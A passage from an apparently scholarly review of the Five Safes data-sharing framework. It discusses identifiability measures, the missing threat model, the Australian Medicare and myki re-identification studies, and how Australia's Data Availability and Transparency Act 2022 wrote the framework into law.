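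Hildenbrand reports that under these levels, any project that used personal information would rate as "Safe Level 1 – Not safe project" and would not go ahead. If a health department wanted to give a clinic a list of named patients to invite for screening, the project would fail no matter how secure the clinic's computers were or how well trained its staff were.

An official could apply that rule with little training, as Hildenbrand wants, but it would prevent any use in which the recipient needs to know who the people are. Hildenbrand infers that the Australian Computer Society (ACS) considers the Five Safes unsuitable for sharing personal information in any circumstances. ACS's later work is more permissive. A 2023 paper included with its submission sets out levels of control for a whole environment, and the highest level is suitable for data about reasonably identifiable people. That level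 requires explicit authority to use the data, expert users, strong governance at every stage and explicit restrictions on release.

Both schemes require judgement. To apply the 2018 rule, an official must decide whether anyone in the data is reasonably identifiable. ACS's *Sharing data in trusted frameworks* (2021) says that whether a number could settle that question depends on context. In the 2023 scheme, a high level of control requires "very skilled" analysts and a moderate level requires "skilled" ones, so somebody has to decide which analysts are "very skilled".

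ACS has tried to measure identifiability with a "Personal Information Factor". The calculation starts with how much an attacker would learn from each entry in a person's record, measured in bits. If a column has four equally likely values, finding out the right one is worth 2 bits, because 2² = 4. Adding up the columns gives the information in the whole row. The factor for the dataset is the largest value, across all rows, of:

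information in the row ÷ number of identical rows

For example, a file might record each person's sex (two values), region (four) and diagnosis (eight), with all the values in each column equally likely. Each row then holds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. If anyone has a unique combination, the factor is 6 ÷ 1 = 6. If three people share the rarest combination, the factor is 6 ÷ 3 = 2.

ACS acknowledges several limitations. The calculation treats every column as independent. If the custodian added a column naming the capital of each region, the factor for a file with a unique row would rise from 6 to 8, although anyone who knew the region would learn nothing new. The factor also has no maximum and, in ACS's words, "does not give an absolute measure of identifiability". It counts bits without regard to their sensitivity, so three bits about a diagnosis count the same as three bits about a favourite colour.

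ACS therefore recommends using the factor for comparison. A custodian can compare a new dataset with one that it has long considered safe to share in a similar environment, and remove detail if the new one scores higher. Green and Ritchie similarly argue that models are most useful for assessing relative risk. Because this method uses the past decision as the standard, it would repeat any mistake in that decision.

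The New South Wales government used the factor when it published daily COVID-19 infection data. According to the Australian Computer Society, officials used it to estimate the most information that could be revealed if someone identified a person in the data. They then aggregated and obscured some details before release. The score helped them find and reduce a risk, but they still had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

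ACS wants the Act to make participants record such a score for the risk that remains after they apply their controls. It also wants every agreement to conform to international standards on data use, or to an equivalent or stronger method approved by an independent assessor. Its two example standards cover terminology and general guidance, so conforming to them might not settle how much risk is acceptable. The assessor could be more useful, because someone outside the custodian would have to accept the custodian's reasoning.

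### Adding more dimensions

Other proposals would add headings to the framework. The first five in this table come from ACS, "safe return" comes from the UK Health Data Research Alliance, and "safe law" comes from Groos and van Veen.

| Proposed dimension | What it would cover | Green and Ritchie's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Whether the organisation has agreed procedures and follows them | Most custodians already consider this under people |
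| Lifecycle | Archiving, and changes in sensitivity over time | Might help to connect the stages of a project, but fits the existing framework |
| Outcomes | What people eventually do with the results | Overlaps with projects and outputs |
| Use | The effect of using the results, apparently in an ethical sense | Overlaps with projects, outputs and outcomes |
| Response | Dealing with accidents | Planning for people and computer systems normally includes this |
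| Return | Sending results back to the original data holder, which can re-identify patients and treat them | A wider class of output |
| Law | Compliance with the law, as an absolute requirement | Projects may already cover it |

Green and Ritchie object in general to adding headings because the distinctions between them weaken as they multiply, which makes each one harder to consider separately. Too many divisions may also lead to micromanagement and turf wars. They add that most of the proposals concern implementation. A custodian can consider every heading and still plan the project badly or train people poorly, whether the list has five headings or more. Culnane and colleagues also oppose adding dimensions, because they see the framework as a house of cards and think extra levels would only increase false confidence.

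Green and Ritchie welcome ACS's critique for challenging assumptions. They accept that a separate "safe response" heading might force organisations to face the possibility of a breach. ACS also asked where artificial intelligence belongs in the framework. Green and Ritchie report a debate over whether it counts as people, settings or outputs, and cite a review by Jefferson and colleagues which found that the existing framework could handle AI models.

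ACS has good reason to look beyond the release of results. It describes a council that wants to map the temperature of a lake using sensors near isolated homes. The readings might reveal whether anyone is at home, so the council limits who can see them and publishes only aggregated results. This deals with confidentiality, but ACS also asks who is responsible if the published results cause harm, and whether the people who use them know enough to interpret them correctly. It also thinks the framework neglects the question "safe for whom?"

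A custodian could deal with these questions under the existing "projects" heading, which has grown to include the costs and benefits of the work. It would still need to ask them, since the usual question about outputs is only whether they disclose anything confidential.

Hildenbrand also disputes Green and Ritchie's reply on "safe law". She says data protection laws may leave open how to protect personal information, but they tend to be very clear about the purposes for which an organisation may use it. The law, not the framework, therefore already gives a custodian a firm standard for those purposes.

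### Checklists and risk tiers

CADRE is an Australian academic project to build a shared platform for requests to use sensitive data. McEachern and colleagues planned it so that researchers and custodians could exchange standard information instead of starting again with each request. The platform would connect facts that bear on more than one dimension, such as a researcher's employer, training, ethics approval and location. It would also treat organisations as a separate concept. Green and Ritchie are more comfortable with this than with adding a new "safe", because they see it as a refinement of the people dimension.

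They describe CADRE's approach as a checklist that makes data managers more consistent, and they look to it for the explicit guidance that the framework lacks. It should help reduce the variation that McEachern found, since two custodians would at least have the same evidence. But custodians must still decide whether a course that a researcher has completed is good enough for the data, and a careless custodian could fill in a longer checklist without making that judgement.

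PRiAM goes further and proposes that custodians list their criteria for assessing privacy risk and use them to sort proposals into tiers, each of which can lead to a particular decision about sharing. This avoids much of Green and Ritchie's case against measurement, because tiers need only an order and a rule for each, not a common unit. Custodians might still choose different criteria, but outsiders could see the differences and challenge them. A custodian could also set its own criteria too low, so the tiers would amount to a standard of safety only if a regulator or some other outsider set the minimum.

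## The missing threat model and the treatment of risk over time

Anyone who sets a minimum level of protection must decide whom the data need protection from. Security engineers record this decision in a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and can do, and what the defences must withstand. The engineers then test the design against these attackers and fix the weaknesses they find.

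In their 2020 critique, Culnane, Rubinstein and David Watts use cryptographic key length as an example. Engineers rate a key length as secure against a certain level of attacker until a certain date. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker can try 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) keys a second. An 80-bit key has 2⁸⁰ possible values, so trying them all would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 35,000 years. If attackers' computers double in speed every two years, the same search will take about one year after 30 years of improvement. An engineer could approve this key for records that must stay secret for ten years but reject it for those that must stay secret for fifty.

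Culnane and Rubinstein say the Five Safes has no threat model, because a custodian using it evaluates safety instead of risk. They compare the custodian to a cyclist who checks the helmet, lights and bell before a ride. These precautions do little against a drunk or speeding driver, who is the greater danger. A cyclist who thought about risk would still check the equipment, but would also consider the weather, the hour, the route and the traffic before deciding whether to ride. In data sharing, the driver corresponds to another dataset that someone could match with the records. The custodian does not control that dataset and may not know it exists.

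Green and Ritchie would not accept the contrast between safety and risk. They describe the framework as focused on reducing risk, and they want custodians to judge each control by whether it meaningfully reduces a risk they have identified. But the framework has no step requiring custodians to identify those risks.

### What the five questions leave out

Green and Ritchie list typical questions for each dimension. The table sets some of them against four kinds of attacker that worry the critics.

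| Possible attacker | Closest question on the list | What the custodian might not consider |
|---|---|---|
| An approved user who is curious about a neighbour or partner | Are users likely to follow procedures? | Whether anyone would notice the search |
| An accredited user who lies about the project | What is the purpose of the request? | How anyone would discover the lie |
| An outsider who has broken into an approved user's computer | Does the computer system prevent unauthorised use? | Whether the system could tell the outsider from the user |
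| An outsider with other data to match | Do the data contain more detail than the project needs? | What other data exist and who has them |

A custodian can answer all five questions without considering any of these attackers, though a careful one might consider them all. The biggest gap is in the last row. The data question is often framed as whether there is a disclosure risk "in the data itself", but most re-identification depends on outside information.

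In their submission on the Australian Bill, Culnane and Rubinstein say that its enforcement measures are aimed at overt breaches, such as someone publishing a whole dataset by mistake. Such measures may be acceptable for recipients who have a reason to behave well, such as wanting more data later. Culnane and Rubinstein call this a "weak threat model". On this view, the scheme assumes a certain kind of user, but nobody has written the assumption down or asked what happens if it is wrong.

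### The Medicare records

The main evidence for the objection comes from two Australian datasets whose custodians believed nobody could identify the people in them. In August 2016 the federal Department of Health published the medical and pharmaceutical claims of a random 10% of Australians, some dating back to 1984. The department had encrypted patients' and doctors' identification numbers. It also gave only the year of birth, merged the states into four regions, deleted rare items and moved each patient's dates by up to 14 days.

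Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) describe in *Health Data in an Open World* how they defeated these measures. They first guessed the encryption method from the department's published description and decrypted the doctors' numbers. The department took the file down the day it learned of this. The researchers then tried to identify patients from ordinary facts, without decrypting anything.

Teague first searched the file for herself. It contained 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Only 59 of them had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those lived in Victoria. None matched her children's exact birthdays, so she was not in the sample. If she had been, the details on a typical Wikipedia page would have been enough to find her.

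The researchers next wrote 43 queries about public figures, using news stories and online biographies that mentioned childbirths, sports injuries or operations. Seven queries returned exactly one record. A single match can still be wrong, because the person may be among the 90% of Australians missing from the file and merely resemble someone in it. Culnane and colleagues checked four of the matches against separate government counts of each procedure by month, state and age group, and calculated that the chance of a mistake was at most 50%, 67%, 80% and 90%. They thought that three or four of the seven matches were probably right. They also used the counts to show that a record that seemed to belong to a senator with tuberculosis was a false match, since four people in his age group and state had taken the tuberculosis test at about that time.

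Blurring the data further would have reduced the risk but not removed it. More than 55,000 women in the file were unique by their year of birth and the dates they had children, even after allowing for the 14-day shift. A 28-day shift would still have left 30,000 of them unique. A 90-day shift would have left more than 9,000 and seriously damaged many studies of pregnancy.

A health insurer could have identified people on a much larger scale. Of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique yearly total of Medicare benefits. An insurer has its own records of many of the same payments, so it could add them up, match the totals and see decades of former customers' treatment. Culnane and colleagues doubt that anyone would ever report such re-identification.

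The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2018), the federal privacy regulator, found that the doctors were reasonably identifiable but the patients were not, because finding them took so many steps and a match was so hard to confirm. It nevertheless accepted that the researchers had probably re-identified a small number of people.

### The Melbourne travel cards

In July 2018 Public Transport Victoria gave the organisers of a data science competition three years of records from myki, the state's travel card. The file covered 15.1 million cards and recorded the place and time, to the second, of 1.8 billion touch-ons and touch-offs. The agency had replaced each card's number with a new one, but the new number still linked all the journeys made with that card. Anyone could download the file, and the competition's website told participants "you can do what you like with the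 data".

In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019) identified themselves, an acquaintance and a stranger in a file of travel-card records. Culnane and Rubinstein had registered their cards, so they could look up the exact times of their recent journeys. One journey time narrowed the file to 59 cards for Culnane and 48 for Rubinstein, and a second narrowed it to one card for each of them.

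Culnane then looked for the card of an acquaintance who had once boarded a tram with him after a seminar. Four other cards had touched on at the same stop within five seconds of his. Two were concession cards and one had hardly ever been used, so the fourth had to be the acquaintance's, and he confirmed its expiry date. The researchers also identified a stranger, a state politician who often tweeted about trains. Only two politicians' travel passes had ever been used at the station beside his office, one of them just once. The journeys on the other pass matched all 18 tweets the researchers checked. Three of those tweets would have identified him even if he had used an ordinary card.

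Culnane and colleagues tested whether less precise times would have helped by picking journeys at random from one week and counting how many cards those journeys singled out. They assumed that an attacker knew where each journey began.

| Precision of the time | Journeys the attacker knows | Cards that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | Nearly 80% |
| Five minutes | 2 | More than 60% |
| Hour | 3 | More than 50% |
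| Day | 3 | Nearly 30% |

The state's regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), also investigated. OVIC's *Disclosure of myki travel information* (2019) lists people with a reason to search the file, including advertisers, stalkers, parents in custody disputes and violent people looking for a spouse who had left. Data61, the government research group that analysed the file for OVIC, thought someone with Excel skills and a little spare time could do a simple search for one person. OVIC concluded that the identities of a substantial proportion of travellers could reasonably be ascertained, and that the agency had broken the law.

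The two regulators applied similar legal tests to similar kinds of file, but they reached different conclusions about whether the people in them could be identified. Someone searching the travel file could be more confident that a match was correct, because that file covered most cards, while the other was a 10% sample. The regulators also considered different attackers. OAIC stressed how hard it would be for an outsider to confirm a match, while OVIC considered spouses and colleagues, who already know where someone was on a particular evening.

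### What two open releases can show

Both files were on the open internet, so any protection had to come from the data itself. Neither release was a fair test of the Five Safes. The Department of Health started using the framework for new requests only after it withdrew the Medicare file. Public Transport Victoria had no obligation to use it, and OVIC found that the agency had considered only the data dimension.

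According to OVIC, attention to the other dimensions might have added a fixed list of participants, a contract forbidding them to identify anyone or pass on the file, and a secure system to hold it. The framework's defenders can therefore reasonably say that both custodians used too little of the Five Safes. Some of the remedies Culnane and colleagues proposed in 2017, such as controlled access, licences with penalties, and giving researchers only the parts of a dataset they need, would also fit under the framework's headings.

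OVIC also considers the framework unsuitable for open data, whereas Green and Ritchie apply it to open files too. Either way, the custodian must still estimate what an unknown attacker could find out, and the framework does not help with that.

The studies do not show how often people attack such files, because the researchers were testing the data and could not see what other users did. They also do not measure the risk inside a secure research environment, where the custodian can log every search.

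Re-identifications of open files are also relevant to files that custodians share privately. The same records would identify the same people if a company received them under contract. According to the travel-card study, outsiders can examine an open file and expose its faults, but they cannot check one shared under a private agreement. The lack of known re-identifications from private sharing is therefore only weak evidence that the files are sound.

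### Approval given once

Culnane and Rubinstein also object that the Five Safes deals with risk at a single moment, although several factors that determine risk keep changing. Agencies publish new datasets that someone could match with old ones, and re-identification techniques improve. A user who was trustworthy when the custodian approved them may later have a grievance, a debt or a new employer. The Medicare study describes its threat model as "very strong" because, decades from now, someone might still be examining a file released today, with far more information to match it against.

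Both Australian releases went wrong partly because officials relied on an old assessment. The Department of Health had borrowed its methods from an earlier series of pharmaceutical data releases, which the Bureau of Statistics had reviewed in 2013 and judged to carry minimal risk. The earlier data went only to approved researchers, who had to apply again for every new use and accept conditions on storage and destruction. In 2016 fewer than 20 clients had access to that data, whereas the open file was downloaded about 1,500 times in a month. The OAIC found that the circumstances were too different for it to be appropriate to rely on the earlier review.

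Public Transport Victoria completed its privacy assessment in January 2018, before the contents of the file were decided. Its legal team advised staff to repeat it if the project changed. The file then grew from one year of records to three and gained the codes that marked out police officers, politicians and children, but nobody repeated the assessment.

The custodians made these changes themselves before release, so a second assessment would have taken little effort and might have prevented the harm. Changes after release are harder to deal with. When the competition ended, the organisers took the travel file off their website, but one participant posted a full copy on a blog, where it remained until January 2019. A custodian can close a user's account in a secure research environment the day a new danger appears. If the user has downloaded the file under licence, the custodian can order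 its deletion but must take the user's word that this has happened. If the file is open, the custodian can do nothing useful. The less control a custodian keeps after release, the less repeated assessment can achieve and the more the first decision matters.

Risk can also fall over time. Travellers with registered cards could look up only their last six months of journeys. OVIC decided not to recommend an early public warning because it would have publicised the re-identification method while those six months still overlapped with the dates in the file. By early 2019 the dates no longer overlapped, so travellers who had not kept their own records had lost the easiest way to find their own trips in the data.

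A custodian can repeat a Five Safes assessment, with or without the proposed "lifecycle" dimension, and Green and Ritchie's project questions include what will happen to the data at the end. But the framework does not set a date after which an approval lapses unless someone renews it, comparable to the date attached to a recommended cryptographic key length.

### Careless users and worst-case attackers

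Statisticians object that they have been modelling attackers since the 1970s. They commonly divide the risk into two parts:

probability of identification = probability of an attempt × probability that the attempt succeeds

The Medicare and travel-card studies are about the second part. The framework's defenders mostly argue about the first.

Green and Ritchie list the assumptions an analyst must make before calculating either, including the attacker's method, motive, time and resources, what the attacker already knows, which other datasets and published statistics are available, what similar results will appear in future, and whether the attacker can try more than once. They therefore call claims to objectivity "spurious", but the same list would make a good outline for a threat model. A custodian has more reason to write the assumptions down if the answer depends so heavily on them.

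In *User-centred threat identification for anonymised microdata* (2019), Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie criticise the habit of planning for the worst case. Analysts typically imagine an intruder with almost unlimited time and an accurate copy of much of the same data. Some software even uses the original file as the intruder's copy. Hafner and colleagues argue that individual records in real commercial databases match those in official surveys poorly. They add that the usual worst case is only the worst one that can be handled mathematically, since no amount of anonymisation would help if someone leaked the original records. In their case study, a file of business survey data for licensed researchers, the conventional worst-case approach would have altered every value of every continuous variable. By considering how researchers would actually use the file, they altered fewer than 1% of the values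 of one variable.

Hafner and colleagues draw their evidence about users from a secure facility that received about 6,000 visits over ten years. Staff recorded three deliberate misuses and about ten mistakes, none of which was an attempt to identify anyone. In the worst case Hafner's team mentions, researchers exploited a flaw in the controls to download a dataset piece by piece over several months, because they wanted it on their own computers. Managers of other facilities and licensed files told the team of similar experiences.

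This is good evidence that mistakes and shortcuts are more common than malice, but it doesn't rule out a rare malicious user. If staff would have noticed every attempt and each visit carried the same independent risk, seeing none in 6,000 visits would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one in 2,000, or roughly three attempts in ten years at this facility. Staff may also miss attempts. Hafner and colleagues call the possibility of undiscovered breaches "theoretically true but not practically helpful", yet the piecemeal download shows that data could leave for months through a gap that a malicious user could also have found.

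Hafner and colleagues' point about poor matching is also weaker for administrative records than for surveys. An insurer's and Medicare's records of a payment come from the same transaction, so they may agree to the cent. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may hold the source data in such cases, but say that linking the records is difficult in practice.

For licensed and secure files, they conclude that a custodian worried about intruders should improve accreditation instead of altering the data. This would work if accreditation reliably kept dishonest people out, which the critics dispute in their house-of-cards argument. For public files, they accept that intruders could be a genuine risk, because one malicious person anywhere, now or later, would be enough. They add that no law requires protection against every possible attack. German law, for example, treats a dataset as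 anonymous if extracting someone's information would cost more than the information is worth.

That rule describes an attacker who weighs the downsides of an attack against its rewards. Hafner and colleagues describe a different one, the researcher who cuts corners. So they still want custodians to use a threat model, but a more realistic one. The Five Safes also leaves out this step.

### Whether an uncertain threat model is better than none

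Mackey, Elliot and O'Hara (2016), in *Anonymisation Decision-making Framework*, say that nobody can guard against re-identification without a clear idea of "what it is you are guarding against". But *Functional Anonymisation and the Data Environment* warns that an attacker may have "an unpredictably wide range of information". A custodian therefore cannot list everything an attacker might know, and cannot calculate how well a dataset resists re-identification in the way an engineer calculates the time needed to search through encryption keys.

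An incomplete model is enough to settle some questions. Suppose the Department of Health did not know whether one user in 10,000 or one in 100 would try to identify a patient. Counting one user for each of the 1,500 downloads, it should have expected between 0.15 and 15 attempts. With the 20 approved clients of the earlier scheme, it should have expected between 0.002 and 0.2. The expected number is 75 times higher for the open file at either rate, and the true difference was probably larger because nobody had vetted the people who downloaded it. The department could therefore have seen, without knowing the rate, that the old review did not apply. Green and Ritchie already accept models for comparisons of this kind.

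The harder objection to threat models is that both Australian custodians had something like one. The Department of Health told the regulator that it had applied a "motivated intruder" test, which asks whether a reasonably competent person without specialist skills could identify anyone. The department thought it extremely unlikely that someone with expertise in decryption would try to decrypt the doctors' numbers. But people on Twitter were discussing the weakness in the encryption weeks before Culnane and colleagues reported it. Public Transport Victoria wrote that an attacker would need "basically a travel diary" to find someone's card. Data61 later found that two scans, with times known to the nearest ten minutes, were unique in 61.9% of cases.

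A bad threat model can do more harm than none, because officials may stop looking for danger once a written assessment has ruled it out. OVIC found that the transport agency's assessment created "a false sense of security", which lasted even after a participant had reported identifying a friend. But both mistaken claims were easy to test because they were in writing. Any employee with a registered card could have checked the claim about the travel diary by searching for two of their own journeys.

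The New South Wales transport agency had its assumptions tested before it published similar data in 2016. It released only the number of people touching on or off at each place in each quarter of an hour, with differential privacy applied to the totals. Someone who knew one of a person's journeys could not use it to find the rest, but researchers also could not follow a journey from one stop to another. Data61 prepared the file, and the agency then hired Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague to look for weaknesses. They judged the protection sufficient but recommended stronger differential privacy for future releases. All parties published their methods.

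## How Australia wrote the Five Safes into law and what critics of the Bill said

When Public Transport Victoria released its travel-card file in 2018, no law required it to use the Five Safes. South Australia already had such a law, and the federal government had begun consulting on a much larger one.

### From the Bureau of Statistics to Parliament

The Australian Bureau of Statistics started using the framework in 2015 to share its own data. South Australia's Public Sector (Data Sharing) Act 2016 then applied it across the state's government. The Act covers law enforcement data and overrides all other state legislation. South Australia has no privacy statute for its public sector, only a Cabinet instruction that Hildenbrand considers weaker than other states' laws.

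In March 2016 the federal Treasurer, Scott Morrison, asked the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, to examine access to public and private data. A year later the Commission estimated that wider use of public sector data could add up to $64 billion a year to economic output. It found agencies' data-sharing agreements "unnecessarily complicated and time consuming", and recommended relying on principles modelled on the Five Safes. It also wanted a new law to override legal barriers to sharing. By then, the Bureau had used the framework for about two years, and South Australia's Act was at most 15 months old.

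The government consulted widely on the new law. It published an issues paper in 2018, a discussion paper and a guide to the five principles in 2019, and a draft Bill in September 2020. It introduced the Bill that December. The Office of the National Data Commissioner, the unit in charge of the scheme, also published three privacy impact assessments. The last, Information Integrity Solutions' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2021), is dated 11 weeks after the Bill was introduced.

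Consultation collected opinions on the proposals but did not show whether the framework worked. Hildenbrand finds "an apparent absence of critical examination" in the way Australian statutes adopted it. In the Bill's explanatory memorandum, the government called the principles "a key safeguard" and described the Five Safes as internationally recognised. Hildenbrand quotes a more cautious view from Ritchie and Green in 2020, that Australia's adoption was "a substantial leap beyond current practices in other countries" and "more of a risk than a piecemeal approach".

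When Western Australia consulted on its own privacy and data-sharing law in 2019, Pip Brennan and colleagues told the state government that they could find no privacy regulator anywhere that had endorsed the framework. This may be an overstatement, because the paper that Culnane and Rubinstein attached to their submission on the federal Bill lists, among its examples of the framework's adoption, a 2017 guide to de-identification credited jointly to the national science agency and the federal privacy regulator. But using the framework in a guide to de-identification is very different from endorsing it as a legal test for sharing personal information.

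A Senate committee received 31 submissions on the Bill and reported in April 2021. According to Markham's Parliamentary Library digest, *Data Availability and Transparency Bill 2020*, the committee took the unusual step of not saying whether the Senate should pass the Bill. Labor senators called it "deeply flawed" in a dissenting report. Parliament passed an amended version, which took effect on 1 April 2022.

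### What a custodian must do before sharing

Section 13 of the *Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022*, on the Federal Register of Legislation, authorises a federal body to share data it controls if it meets a list of conditions. The main ones are:

- The recipient is an accredited user.
- A registered data sharing agreement covers the project.
- The custodian "is satisfied" that the project is consistent with the five data sharing principles.
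- Any other custodian of the same data has given its authority.
- The sharing complies with separate privacy rules and with a list of prohibitions in section 17, such as one on data that originated with an intelligence agency.

The recipient must also be satisfied that the project follows the principles. Accredited users come from federal, state and territory governments and Australian universities. A company contracted to one of them may still see the data if the agreement allows it. Anyone who recklessly shares data outside these conditions faces up to five years in prison, up from two in the original Bill.

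Section 15 permits data sharing for three purposes: delivering government services, informing government policy and programs, and research and development. It rules out sharing for law enforcement and national security. An agency may use shared data to decide whether someone qualifies for a payment, but not to check a payment already made or to recover an overpayment.

The NSW Council for Civil Liberties cited Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that matched welfare and tax records to demand repayments, as a reason to oppose the Bill. The Act would neither authorise nor prevent a similar scheme, because section 22 leaves other legal powers to share data intact. Robodebt's data matching relied on a separate 1990 statute.

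Sharing data under the Act is voluntary. A custodian may refuse an accredited user's request for any reason, but must explain the refusal within 28 days. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2020) described the Bill as an "optional and alternative authority" for agencies whose existing arrangements did not work.

Suppose a university wants to know whether a rent subsidy keeps people out of hospital, and two federal departments hold the records. Both departments must agree to share them. The data sharing agreement must describe the project and its final output, explain how it serves the public interest, and set out what each party will do to apply the principles. Because the project links individual records from two bodies, a specialist intermediary called an accredited data service provider would normally do the linking. The agreement has no effect until the National Data Commissioner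 registers it.

The agreement must also state when it ends, how often the parties will review it, or both. This partly answers the objection that the Five Safes treats risk as fixed, but the parties could still choose a ten-year term with no review.

### Whether risk may be judged as a whole

Section 16 of the Act turns the five dimensions into five principles. The National Data Commissioner's legally binding *Data Availability and Transparency Code 2022* (2022) adds detail. The table gives the main requirements of the Act and of the Code as first made.

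| Principle | Section 16 of the Act | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Project | The project is appropriate, can reasonably be expected to serve the public interest, and follows ethics processes as appropriate | For most policy and research projects, the arguments that the project serves the public interest must outweigh those against; the parties must follow any ethics process that is already mandatory |
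| People | Only appropriate people get access; the custodian considers the recipient's experience, security and past breaches | Conflicts of interest must be managed; for policy and research, the custodian considers users' qualifications, affiliations and experience |
| Setting | The environment is appropriately controlled, with reasonable security standards | Security must be proportionate to the sensitivity of the data and the risks |
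| Data | Appropriate protections apply, and the parties share and use only the data reasonably necessary | The custodian considers removing or combining details before sharing |
| Output | The user creates only the agreed final output and whatever is needed to produce it | The parties consider how the output will be used and whether to allow its release |

The original output dimension concerned whether results could reveal anything confidential, but the Australian principle mainly limits what outputs the recipient may make. A separate rule on publication, section 20C, forbids releasing output that contains personal information without the person's consent. It also requires the custodian to be satisfied beforehand that a release is authorised.

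Under section 16(11), a custodian must have "applied each principle" in such a way that the risks, "when viewed as a whole", are "appropriately mitigated". It therefore cannot ignore a principle, whereas Green and Ritchie would allow a dimension to have no controls if the combination is appropriate. But because the final test is the overall risk, a custodian may trade between dimensions, applying one principle lightly if it has applied another strictly. A note in the Code repeats this test.

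The Code requires only proportionate security, which makes it easier to trade one safeguard against another. If a custodian removes more detail from a file, the data become less sensitive and a weaker security standard becomes "reasonable". The custodian itself assesses the sensitivity and the risk. Under the Code, recipients outside the federal government may sometimes have to meet federal security standards, but it does not specify when.

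Some requirements are fixed minimums that cannot be adjusted in this way, though they cover only a small part of each principle. A recipient with a conflict of interest that has not been properly managed is not an appropriate person to receive data, however secure its computers are. A policy or research project fails the public interest test if its only benefits go to another country or are commercial benefits for anyone other than an Australian government body or university.

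Most of the remaining requirements depend on judgement. Four of the five principles use "appropriate" or "appropriately" in their opening statement, and the fifth uses "reasonably necessary". The Australian Medical Association told the Senate inquiry that the principles were "inherently subjective" and gave patients no minimum level of privacy protection. Parliament addressed the complaint about privacy more fully than the one about subjectivity, by adding fixed privacy rules outside section 16. A custodian cannot use good security or a worthy project to excuse a breach of those rules.

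### Overriding secrecy laws

Under section 23, sharing that meets the Act's conditions is lawful despite any other federal, state or territory law. Hildenbrand gives the example of the Child Care Act 1972, which strictly limits the use of information collected under it. A custodian could share that information under the 2022 Act, as long as the data sharing agreement named the law that the sharing would otherwise break. The government can make regulations that exempt particular secrecy laws from this override.

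Stuart Robert, the minister responsible for the Bill, said the override was a practical necessity because Parliament would otherwise have to amend more than 500 secrecy provisions. Parliament's human rights committee accepted that the Bill had a legitimate aim, but doubted that its limits on privacy were proportionate. It suggested that the new sharing powers apply only where an existing law specifically invoked them, so that Parliament could consider each kind of record separately. The committee conceded that this might be complex, but said that complexity alone did not show it would be ineffective. Parliament kept the general override.

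The government said it did not intend to override the Privacy Act 1988, and section 16E preserves that Act's operation. Recipients the Privacy Act does not already cover must accept equivalent duties or be subject to a comparable state or territory law. Critics nevertheless said the Bill severely weakened one of the Privacy Act's main protections, Australian Privacy Principle 6, which limits the use of personal information for purposes other than the one it was collected for.

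OAIC (2021), in *Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee inquiry*, explained that Principle 6 already has an exception for disclosures that a law authorises. The Bill would be such a law, so although the Privacy Act would still apply, Principle 6 would no longer prevent disclosures that met the new scheme's conditions. The NSW Information and Privacy Commission said that the draft Bill's purposes were so broad that it would effectively nullify the principle for many disclosures by federal agencies.

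Other parts of the Privacy Act still apply, including the duty to take reasonable steps to keep personal information secure. Hildenbrand worries that officials may work through the long list of conditions in the 2022 Act, assume that nothing else applies, and overlook this duty.

### From research records to named people

The framework was used early on with business surveys and then with anonymised census records. Researchers wanted to learn about groups, so a custodian could usually remove names without harming the work. The Australian Act covers nearly all data that federal bodies lawfully hold, except data held by excluded agencies, and one of its three purposes is to deliver services to particular people.

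Melanie Marks, Anna Johnston and 12 other privacy experts raised this change of scope with the Senate inquiry. In a passage quoted by Hildenbrand, they cited Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, who had criticised using the framework even for de-identified data. The experts considered the framework "even less fit as a replacement for current legal and ethical criteria", because it was not designed to authorise the sharing of personal information. Brennan and colleagues had similarly argued that an agency should turn to the Five Safes only after finding a separate legal authority to share data.

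Brennan and colleagues wanted the legal authority to share data to exist independently of the framework. The Act partly does this, because section 13 gives the authority to share and satisfying the principles is only one of its conditions. But Parliament created that authority and the principles together, and relied on the principles as a safeguard when it removed other legal barriers.

If one agency sends another a person's address and income to fill in part of a benefit application, the first agency cannot remove the identifying details without making the form useless. Checking the output for identifying information would also be pointless, because the output is a form about a named person. (The Code includes "pre-filled forms" among its examples of output.) Protection therefore depends mainly on the project, the people and the setting.

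When a project's only purpose is to deliver services, the Code requires less of officials under the project and people principles. These are two of the principles that still offer protection for such projects, which involve the most identifiable records. The Code treats every such project as serving the public interest, whereas most policy and research projects must pass a weighing test. Its detailed provisions on users' qualifications, affiliations and experience do not apply. The custodian may also assume that the recipient manages conflicts of interest if the recipient states in the agreement that it has an effective system for doing so.

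Other rules partly compensate for this. When an agency provides a service other than a payment, it may receive the recipient's personal information without their consent, but only the minimum needed. To assess eligibility for a benefit or to pay one, it needs the person's consent unless emergency powers apply, so the applicant in the example above would normally have to agree. The Code also lists the kinds of information that count as necessary for each service, such as contact details.

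In Parliament, Robert said that policy and research projects would ordinarily use aggregate data. The Attorney-General's Department (2025) has since said that most data shared under the Act would not need to be personal information. If so, the extension affects a minority of projects, but mistakes or misuse in those projects harm people most directly.

Western Australia adopted the framework despite the advice from Brennan and colleagues. Its Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act 2024 includes "responsible sharing principles", modelled on the Five Safes, that sharing agreements must comply with. The Act also contains privacy principles for the state's public sector, which South Australia lacked when it adopted the framework. The Act had not fully come into force when Hildenbrand wrote in 2025.

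### Consent, de-identification and the public interest

The 2020 Bill dealt with personal information mostly through the five principles. The project principle required consent unless it was "unreasonable or impracticable" to seek it. The data principle required the custodian to share as little personal information as the purpose allowed.

The Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee, which checks proposed laws for effects on individual rights, thought these safeguards were too flexible. The Bill did not set out when seeking consent would be impracticable, or require custodians to use de-identified data when that would be sufficient. The committee asked Robert whether the Bill could include such a requirement and a public interest test that gave priority to privacy.

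Robert replied that the consent wording came from the Privacy Act and that the privacy regulator's guidance explained it. He preferred to leave "public interest" undefined so that its meaning could change with community expectations. The committee was still concerned about how broad the consent exception was, and obtained a promise of further explanation in the Bill's explanatory memorandum.

The medical association expected agencies to use the exception, for example, to disclose large sets of Medicare and pharmaceutical records without asking patients. The file that the Department of Health withdrew in 2016 contained the same kinds of records.

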